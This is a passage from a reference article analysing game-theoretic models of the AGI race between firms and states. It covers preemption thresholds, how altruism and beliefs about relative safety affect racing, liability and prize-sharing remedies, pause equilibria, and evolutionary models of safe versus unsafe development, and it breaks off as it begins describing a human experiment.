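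Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, calculates that this region exists when D is greater than IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). In the example, D must be above 25 if the follower would get a quarter of the value. If the follower would get nothing, any possible catastrophe is enough, however small.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan applied the model to Washington and Beijing. He argued that both can understand the technology is unsafe and still be more afraid of the other side getting it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

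*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for each firm, but they keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

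Tan also considers when a benevolent planner would deploy. The planner adds the two players' payoffs, so it counts the catastrophe's harm to both. It would wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, which is 37.5 when D = 50. A leader that deployed only when it expected to profit would still deploy too early, at 25, because it ignores the follower's losses from a catastrophe. Even the planner's threshold is too low if a catastrophe would also harm billions of other people, since the model includes only the two players' losses.

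### The saviour premium

The loss cancels only if a player thinks its rival's deployment would be exactly as safe as its own. Developers often think otherwise. Let π_self be a player's estimate of its own chance of deploying safely and π_rival its estimate for the rival. With S = 0, the gain from leading rather than following is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is Tan's saviour premium. It grows with D, so for a player that thinks itself safer, a worse catastrophe is an extra reason to deploy. The preemption threshold falls to

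(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

The table gives the thresholds for I = 10 and π_self = 0.8. A player that thinks its rival is equally safe has π_rival = 0.8, and one that thinks its rival is less safe has π_rival = 0.7.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player (D) | Preemption threshold, rival thought equally safe | Preemption threshold, rival thought less safe | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
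|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

As D rises from 50 to 100, a planner would wait much longer, but the player that thinks it is safer stops waiting altogether. If D were higher still, this player would give up 10 to deploy an AI that earned it nothing, just to keep its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

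A player can become more altruistic by counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else as well as to itself, which amounts to having a larger D. A larger D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following if the two players seem equally safe, but it leads a player that thinks itself safer to deploy sooner. Founders of several AI companies gave this kind of reason for entering the race.

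Tan expects a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster that might frighten developers into cooperating, to slow the race only if it leads to new rules. A warning shot could raise everybody's estimate of D without changing who gets the prize. Players who think each other equally safe would then carry on as before, and players who think themselves safer would speed up. Tan does not consider a disaster that also changes developers' opinions of their own safety. A company whose system had caused the accident might conclude that it was no safer than its rivals.

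That would matter because the premium also works in reverse. A player that puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8 has a preemption threshold of 21.4 when D = 50 and 28.6 when D = 100. Greater concern about catastrophe gives this player a reason to let the rival go first. So greater concern makes a developer more cautious if it thinks it is more dangerous than its rival, and less cautious if it thinks it is safer. Tan links the premium to the unilateralist's curse, in which the well-meaning actor who most overestimates the value of a step tends to be the one who takes it.

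### Altruism towards the rival

A player might also care about its rival's payoff. The following derivation is original to this reference and applies the altruism weight α to Tan's payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses the same weight in the prisoner's dilemma.

Let L be the leader's payoff and F the follower's, and suppose that the player thinks both sides equally safe. If it leads, it values the outcome at L + αF. If the rival leads, it values the outcome at F + αL. Its gain from leading is

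(L + αF) − (F + αL) = (1 − α)(L − F).

An egoist gains L − F by deploying first. Altruism shrinks this gain but does not change its sign for any α below 1, so the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. A player that values its rival's payoff at 90% of its own gains only a tenth as much as an egoist, but nothing in this comparison offsets that gain, so it deploys at the same moment an egoist would. At α = 1, it does not care who leads.

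If the player thinks itself safer and S is zero, its gain from leading is

(π_self − απ_rival)V − (1 − α)I + (1 + α)(π_self − π_rival)D.

For a perfect altruist (α = 1) this becomes

(π_self − π_rival)(V + 2D),

which is positive for anyone who thinks itself safer, whatever the AI is worth. The cost I has disappeared because a perfect altruist minds equally who pays it. D counts double because a perfect altruist fears the catastrophe on the rival's behalf as well as its own.

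With V = 5, D = 50 and the same beliefs as before (0.8 and 0.7), an egoist's gain from leading is 4 − 10 + 5 = −1, so it holds back. A perfect altruist's gain is 0.1 × 105 = 10.5, so it deploys. Any α above about 0.09 is enough to make a player deploy. If both players hold such beliefs about each other, two egoists leave this AI undeployed, while two altruists each have a reason to deploy first. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) studies the same sort of reversal in another setting and works out when altruistic populations reach worse equilibria than selfish ones.

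More altruism also cannot make such a player let its rival lead. The gain from leading changes linearly as α goes from 0 (an egoist) to 1 (a perfect altruist). The gain is positive for a perfect altruist, so if it is also positive for an egoist, it is positive at every weight in between.

Altruism does help when a player thinks its rival is safer. Suppose V = 40 and D = 50, and the player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.7 and the rival's at 0.8. An egoist still gains 28 − 10 − 5 = 13 by leading, because it wants the prize. A perfect altruist would lose 14 by leading, so it stands aside, as does any player with α above about 0.48. Within this comparison, the moral explanation of the race holds only if some of the developers now racing believe that a rival is safer.

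### What happens if nobody deploys

So far, each player has compared leading with following, without considering that if it waits, the rival might wait too. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where each side can retaliate after an attack. There, a side that waits keeps the peace, and its payoff is about zero. The expected loss from disaster then counts only against striking, so it no longer cancels, and the threshold for striking rises with D. With S = 0, Tan's formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as his formula for the survival threshold. The cancellation therefore comes from assuming that waiting means following, which is correct only if the rival is sure to deploy.

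To relax that assumption, let p be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. With probability 1 − p, nobody deploys for now and both players get 0. The next table, also original to this reference, shows how large p must be before a player prefers to deploy first. As before, D is 50 and I is 10.

| Value of AGI (V) | Player's beliefs | Egoist | α = 1/2 | Perfect altruist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
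| 30 | Both sides equally safe (0.8) | Always deploys | 13% | Never deploys |
| 30 | Itself safer (0.8 against 0.7) | Always deploys | 6% | 32% |
| 20 | Both sides equally safe | 40% | 75% | Never deploys |
| 20 | Itself safer | 27% | 44% | 54% |
| 5 | Both sides equally safe | Never deploys | Never deploys | Never deploys |
| 5 | Itself safer | Never deploys | 82% | 71% |

These figures support the moral explanation much more strongly. When V is 20 and both sides seem equally safe, an egoist deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to deploy, while a perfect altruist never has a positive reason to deploy. Every altruist in the table is more willing to go first if it believes it is the safer side, but when V is 20 or 30 the altruists are still less willing to do so than the egoist. Altruism makes things worse only when V is 5, because the prize is then not worth the risk to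 the egoist. Since most people in the industry expect AGI to be extremely valuable, the upper rows are probably closer to the situation they think they are in.

Altruism also does something here that reassurance about the rival cannot. At V = 30, an egoist expects to gain 4 by deploying even if it knows that nobody else will. It needs no rival to push it. A player with α above 0.4 gives enough weight to the follower's expected loss of 10 to wait. If both sides are equally safe and the rival will certainly wait, a player deploys only when V exceeds

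(I + (1 + α)(1 − π)D) / π.

At α = 0 this is the survival threshold of 25, and at α = 1 it is the planner's threshold of 37.5. Altruism closes the gap between the two, but only for players who do not expect another player to act first.

A player certain that its rival will deploy faces the same choice as in Tan's comparison, and it will race at any α below 1. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) distinguishes the altruism needed for at least one equilibrium to be best for the group from the altruism needed for every equilibrium to be. At V = 20, with both sides equally safe, one equilibrium is best for the group even without altruism, as in the trust dilemma. But two players who each expect the other to deploy will still race at any level short of perfect altruism.

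Tan's article for the Lowy Institute concludes that "we cannot rely on trust", and that only a restructured game would stop the race. The model supports this less well than it seems to. In the original comparison, trusting the rival to wait makes no difference because a player has no chance to act on that trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* give both sides a stable option to wait, which even self-interested players can take.

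### Whether altruists could agree on who is safer

The altruists who race in these examples disagree about who is more likely to deploy safely. Each puts its own chance at 0.8 and the other's at 0.7. Since they want the same outcome, they have a reason to compare evidence. Suppose they do, and both come to accept 0.8 for player A and 0.7 for player B.

At V = 40 and D = 50, the two players do best together if A deploys. If both are perfect altruists, both want A to lead, so there is no race. Two egoists who accepted the same evidence would keep racing, because A gains 27 by leading and B gains 13 by leading. B would deploy if it got the chance, even though it knows it is the more dangerous developer. Evidence stops the race here only if the player it shows to be less safe cares enough about the other.

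At V = 20, the best outcome is that nobody deploys, because the total payoff would be −14 if A led and −26 if B led. A perfectly altruistic B would never deploy, because even if B were certain that A was about to, B would prefer that A do it. A can work this out, so A has no need to deploy first to stop B, and waits too. Two perfect altruists therefore can't get stuck in mutual defection here, provided that they agree about safety and each knows that the other is altruistic. In the trust dilemma they still could, because each might expect the other to defect. Of all the cases that can be built from Tan's payoffs, this one most strongly supports the view that better people would defuse the race.

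It requires much more than altruism, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. No one has deployed AGI before, so there is no record of accidents to estimate π from. The paper also suggests that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which would keep the players from seeing evidence that might resolve their disagreement. A developer that sincerely thinks it is safer than its rivals also has an altruistic motive to overstate its case, and a rival aware of this would discount its claims.

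Some of the disagreement may have a factual basis. Tan reports a preliminary analysis in which players choose how much to invest in safety research, and players that invest different amounts have different chances of deploying safely. One of them would then be right to think itself safer. But the self-serving bias could lead the other to think itself safer too, and altruism alone does not remove that bias. A developer racing for humanity's sake may find it harder than one racing for money to admit that it is the dangerous one, since the admission would leave it with no reason to race.

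### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes to change the payoffs. One remedy is to make the leader liable for an additional cost, D_private, that the follower does not bear. It stands in only one of the two payoffs, so it does not cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)D_private) / ((1 − 2S)π).

With S = 0, this reaches the planner's threshold when D_private equals 2D, the two players' combined loss. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan's revision replaced the first version's formula, which required no liability when the winner takes everything.

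Nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and an extinction would leave no one to collect the money. Tan therefore wants developers to post capital before they deploy, through catastrophe bonds or an escrow account held by an independent custodian. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money even if no disaster followed. Tan expects this to work best for severe but survivable accidents. Any amount of liability helps, and in the example a liability of 20 would raise the threshold to 17.5. But Tan concedes that a leader might give up its collateral to gain total strategic dominance.

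The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. As the follower's share S grows, there is less to gain by going first. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's when

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

This is one third at D = 50 and 40% at D = 100. If the split is equal, a player that thinks both sides are equally safe never has a reason to go first, since it would lose I and get no more than the follower. Tan thinks it is better to set the share too high than too low, because a delay only postpones benefits, while a catastrophe is permanent.

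Both remedies are designed for players who want the prize, and they work less well on players who want to prevent a rival from causing a catastrophe. With an equal split, the egoist who thinks itself safer by 0.1 gains 0.05V + 0.1D − 10 from leading. At D = 50, it deploys first if V is above 100. At D = 100, it deploys first at any positive V, just as it would without the split. The split does not change a perfect altruist's gain, because the altruist cares about the total. Liability can even make this altruist more eager to lead. If a player forfeits its collateral only when its own deployment goes wrong, an altruist who thinks itself safer expects the rival to forfeit more often, and counts that loss as much as its own. At V = 5 and D = 50, a liability of 100 raises the altruist's gain from leading from 10.5 to 20.5.

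The certificate is a more promising defence against would-be saviours. If an outside body decides whether a system is safe enough to deploy, a developer's high opinion of itself matters less, and a developer that is refused might realise it is wrong. Two altruists who disagree about which of them is safer might still agree on who should judge. Tan also favours verifying how far each side has got, since a player that knows its rival is years away can wait. But he warns that a lagging player may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to deploy, so he recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

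Kapelko objects that liability, windfall clauses and verification all need an authority with the power to coerce, and that no such authority exists above states. He instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker, which would pair laboratories that could profit from sharing computing power, data or designs, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on safety research. Laboratories would join because a deal would be worth more than the fee, and because finding and checking a partner themselves would cost more. Any that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. The scheme wouldn't require laboratories to care about their rivals, but the matchmaker would have to stay out of the race.

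Laboratories that share resources reach deployment sooner, so the fee must cover the danger that the deals create. Kapelko proves that the suicide region then closes in a finite time, provided that the research improves safety without speeding up AI. If too much of it speeds up AI, more deals make matters worse. The proof also assumes that the follower gets some share of the prize. With D = 50, I = 10 and a follower's share of 10%, the region closes once π reaches 97.5%. With a share of 1%, π must reach 99.8%, and with no share the region stays open as long as any risk remains. A voluntary scheme would therefore still depend on some prize-sharing, which Kapelko's matchmaker does not provide.

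Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitments to go slowly could also help in some circumstances, as could a cautious public project that enters the race. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, a company that can convincingly commit to investing more in safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. A company known for its scruples might have the same effect as one bound by contract. But its rivals would have to believe in those scruples, and if it entered the race because it trusted nobody else to be careful, they would have reason to expect it to hurry.

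## Models in which self-interested players stop

In Tan's model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), a player that waits does not lower the risk of catastrophe, because its rival deploys instead. In other models, holding back can lower the risk or lead a rival to hold back too. In some of these, players who care only about themselves stop, because racing is bad for the racer. If these models are right, ending the race requires people who understand their own interests, but they need not be any kinder than the present players.

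### A pause between two selfish states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

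A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. These payoffs match those in the 2013 race model, with W in place of enmity. But here uncontrolled superintelligence causes both states a loss of C, which can be any size, so disaster can be much worse for a state than defeat. A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

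Racing makes a state more likely to win. If its rival pauses, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, its chance against an equally capable rival rises from 50% to 82%. The table gives a state's expected payoff in that case, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1).

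| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. At C = 5 they are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. At C = 10 each does better to pause whatever the other does. The game changes at C = 1.59 and again at C = 8.86. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to 0.81 and 5.91 at W = 0.7. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, to 0.76 and 2.16 at σ = 0.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

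If one state is ahead, the results are less regular. The next table uses the same formulas, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 73% | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
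| 88% | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A leader with a comfortable margin pauses at a fairly low C because it will probably win anyway. That can tempt the laggard to gamble, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. At a higher C the laggard pauses too, and a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

The first threshold depends heavily on the 15% risk. At that level it looks easy to pass, because extinction would surely be more than 1.59 times as bad for a state as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, but the model's figure should be the danger that governments believe racing adds to a careful approach. If a government put that risk at 1% and racing brought the same gain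 in speed, the government would join a mutual pause only if C were above about 38.

Roussel and colleagues cite evidence that governments and the public are becoming more worried: a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. Decision-makers could still put C low despite this concern. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth it.

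The essay contrasts self-interest with moral appeals, which it says have "consistently failed to move the strategic needle". Yet in its model, altruistic states need much less fear to pause than selfish ones. If each of two equal states gives the other's payoff an altruism weight α of 1/2, the thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86 fall to 0.20 and 2.62 (calculated for this report). Above a weight of about 0.9, a state pauses even against a racing rival and even if C is zero, because it hardly minds who wins and its own restraint makes a safe outcome more likely.

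### When a shared cost outweighs a head start

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, a research organisation that advises policymakers. Each of two countries follows either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

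The example below uses A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, which are invented numbers.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Own expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | (A + B)/2 | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | (A + B)/2 − c | 6 | 4 |

Mutual restraint is stable when the cost c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.8 here. This threshold is the part of the first-mover advantage of 6 that a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, and it is always less than half of that advantage.

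In the last two rows, however, c appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out, as fear of disaster does in Tan's model. A country that expects its rival to accelerate gains 1.8 by accelerating too, however large the shared cost. Mutual acceleration is therefore always stable in this game, and a high c only adds mutual restraint as a second stable outcome. Altruism with weight α multiplies the cost needed for restraint by (1 − α)/(1 + α), so at c = 1 a weight above 0.29 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But no weight below 1 restrains a country that is sure its rival will accelerate.

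Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance h that AGI arrives in each round. Suppose that if one country accelerates, the other finds out after one round and both then accelerate for good. If there are no profits along the way, restraint requires c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, a cost c of 1 is then enough as long as h is below 56%, since a country that cheats gets only one round's head start and will probably not reach AGI in that round. Profits along the way help restraint if careful development earns more than a mutual race, and hurt it if accelerating alone is very profitable. The threat of retaliation depends on noticing the cheating, so Abraham and colleagues expect mistrust to persist without ways to verify what a rival is doing.

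### The case for racing, taken on its own terms

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. These people assume that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they hold, racing would endanger the state that races.

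If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centres where it was being built. Secrecy would probably not prevent an attack, because a project that large is hard to hide. If the rival's spies could steal the work, the rival might keep up and have less reason to attack, but the builder would then lose its lead.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI gives a decisive advantage, as assumed, a failure of control would be both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate its probability. It would be worse because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its maker's too. It would be more likely because the system would have to improve very suddenly to get ahead of every rival, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

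A third danger is that, if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own compatriots as well. The project could then end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. In their illustrative trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A selfish state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The trust dilemma earlier in this reference required a two-in-three chance. Altruism would lower the threshold further, but the threshold is already so low that this could not matter much.

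Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, but a real government might see the payoffs differently. A state that wanted to dominate others, or was confident it could control its AI system, could value winning alone at more than 2. For such a state, the game could be a prisoner's dilemma, and more modest or less hostile leaders might choose differently.

Another of the paper's examples shows that even a state that wants only security can choose to build superintelligence. The United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as a loss of control. It builds because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from waiting.

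Someone concerned for humanity as a whole might focus on the risk of losing control, which is only 2% if the state waits and China would be just as likely to keep control. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position of this kind about the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But a humanitarian who thought Chinese dominance more than about 44% as bad as losing control would still build. Inspections that cut the 20% risk to below 10% would stop the purely self-interested state too. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and the economy would not depend on it.

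### Firms that race at a loss and firms that slow down

Companies have less to lose than states, and they have no armies. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race at a loss once their number passes a critical point. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety work to speed.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, firms can use extra computing power for safety work as well as speed, but above it, the extra power intensifies the race. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many.

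These firms would accept restraint if it bound everybody. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may have selfish reasons to ask for industry-wide rules, since common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. A chief executive who asks for regulation while investing billions is therefore not necessarily altruistic or hypocritical. A firm that withdrew from the race might be a better example of altruism. If having fewer competitors makes the race safer, its withdrawal would help everyone, but the firm would lose its chance of winning. However, an altruist who thought their own laboratory was the most careful would stay in the race.

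The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down without leaving the race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. A disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate a and shrink with its rival's at rate b. The key parameter is λ, which measures how dangerous a race would be.

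- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)a, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is higher still, keeping a safe pace remains an equilibrium, but racing regardless does not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that kept to the safe pace would give up very little growth. Safety research supports restraint in this model, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues it could tempt states to deploy.

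Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more when they race together than when they hold back together, so caring about each other gives them no reason to stop. They would have to care about people outside the industry, whose losses the model omits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if firms counted social losses. In this model, moral motivation can contribute most when the firms think the danger to themselves is small.

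### People who race without being in a race

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that the number of people racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Racers may be like chess champions who play fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions' behaviour shows what they are trying to do, but they have misunderstood what they stand to gain. Grace also compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

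Grace objects to people using the word "race" to excuse imposing great risks on others, or to argue that coordination isn't worth trying because the other side's incentives will keep it from changing course. Both arguments depend on racing being the best selfish move, which she thinks nobody has shown.

But people who race need not have misunderstood the game. They may think that advanced AI will probably be very beneficial. Or they may be in a trust dilemma and expect their rivals to race, in which case racing is the best selfish choice after all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty between Washington and Beijing "fanciful". That expectation may be wrong too. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates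 on the most advanced models. If so, the United States is partly racing against a competitor with a different goal, and better information would slow the American race without making anyone more altruistic.

### Why these models disagree with models of a race to deployment

The models disagree largely because they differ on whether a player can wait without losing. Tan's game ends when one player deploys, and he compares only leading with following. In this section's models, neither side has to go ahead at full speed, so mutual restraint is possible. Racing becomes unstable only if a player can also reduce the danger by holding back alone. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a player cannot do this, so a race can always persist. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so the leader can remove it for a time by slowing down while the follower catches up.

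Roussel and colleagues get a similar effect by defining a pause generously. A paused state still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racer, and when both pause, one of them eventually builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. Suppose instead that a pausing state stops completely. If both stop, both get 0, and if only one stops, the other wins, with the same 15% risk. Under the same payoffs, a mutual pause is then stable only when C exceeds 5.67, compared with 1.59 before, and mutual racing is stable however large C becomes. The result that selfish states would pause whatever their rivals did therefore depends on a paused state still being able to win the race.

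In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agreement not to build becomes stable when the perceived probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W here is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two governments with the same motives can therefore act differently if only one of them believes its safety researchers' warnings about the risk.

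Two sides that both prefer restraint may still race if they can't see whether the other is holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of hidden progress depends on the level of danger. At intermediate levels, the firms can keep a safe pace only if each releases its new systems soon enough after building them. At high levels, they can keep that pace however long the delay. But with any delay, racing together is also an equilibrium, so even great danger does not guarantee that they stop.

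These models may also assume more altruism than they appear to. The self-interested player in most of them is a country, and a leader who serves a country's interests already cares about hundreds of millions of other people. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election every four years may put short-term interests ahead of the nation's long-term good. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. For such a person, the gain from winning might be about as large as the loss from doom, and by the formula above they would race at any risk below 50%. A leader who also cared about young people and people not yet born would have more to lose from doom and less to gain from rushing.

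## An experiment with people playing an AI race

The models so far mostly assume that players work out their payoffs and act on them. Real people might copy a competitor, take risks because they hate to lose, or hold back out of habit. In July 2026, two researchers released a study in which pairs of people played a simplified AI race for money. They adapted the rules from a model of developers who learn by imitating each other. That model also suggests when cooperative motives could make a difference.

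### Three zones of risk

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. In each round they share a small market benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. A developer that skips safety work saves the cost and works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

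Suppose the race is short, so the prize outweighs everything else. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round, where 1 equals the prize divided by the number of rounds that safe development takes.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)s |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)s/2 |

The speed s raises the unsafe payoffs because a developer that finishes sooner earns more per round. Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)s/2, which means that

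p > 1 − 1/s.

But imitation favours safe development only if it pays better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1/2 to exceed (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two boundaries are at about 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster (p) | What is best for developers as a group | What imitation leads to |
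|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | All safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | All safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in the middle zone, because safety rules would hold back useful innovation below it and developers above it are careful anyway.

Cooperative motives could change the outcome only in the middle zone too. Han and colleagues leave altruism out, but one can add it by giving every developer an altruism weight of α. The upper boundary then becomes

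p > 1 − (1 + α) / ((3 − α)s).

At s = 1.5, an altruism weight of 1/2 lowers this boundary from 78% to 60%. A weight of 1 lowers it to 33%, so the middle zone disappears. Below 33%, developers who care about each other still skip safety work, because skipping it benefits them both.

The analysis so far includes only the developers' payoffs. Suppose that in a disaster, outsiders also lose nine times as much as the developer. Safe development is then better overall once p exceeds about 3%, but selfish developers still choose unsafe development up to 78%, so the dilemma covers most of the range. Below 33%, altruism could resolve it only if it extended to the public, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outsiders might also benefit from getting AI sooner, which would raise the 3% threshold.

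Han and colleagues also consider disasters that hurt the other racer as well as the one that caused them. In a short race this doesn't move either boundary, since a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose. With five teams instead of two, imitation favours safety only at a higher risk of disaster, above 94%, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

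The conclusion reverses when the prize is far off and developers depend on the market benefits of each round. If those benefits are four times the cost of safety work and nobody detects unsafe work, developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move can make safety the norm once p exceeds 25%. But as long as p is below 50%, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues would therefore encourage risk-taking, again without counting the effects on anyone outside the industry.

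In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers in networks instead. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe work became less common at almost every level of risk, but a regular grid made hardly any difference. The researchers suggest that intervening with a minority of participants could influence the whole population. If so, the character of a few prominent developers might matter more than the average character of all developers, provided that the others copy them.

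*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down unsafe rivals, such as by reporting them or refusing to collaborate, but slow themselves down too. If a safe developer can stop an unsafe rival completely by stopping too, and the prize is large, imitation favours such developers throughout the middle zone. Copying the rival's last move does not help in a short race, because a rival that cuts corners first keeps its lead.

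### How the experiment worked

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most of those who did not finish ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

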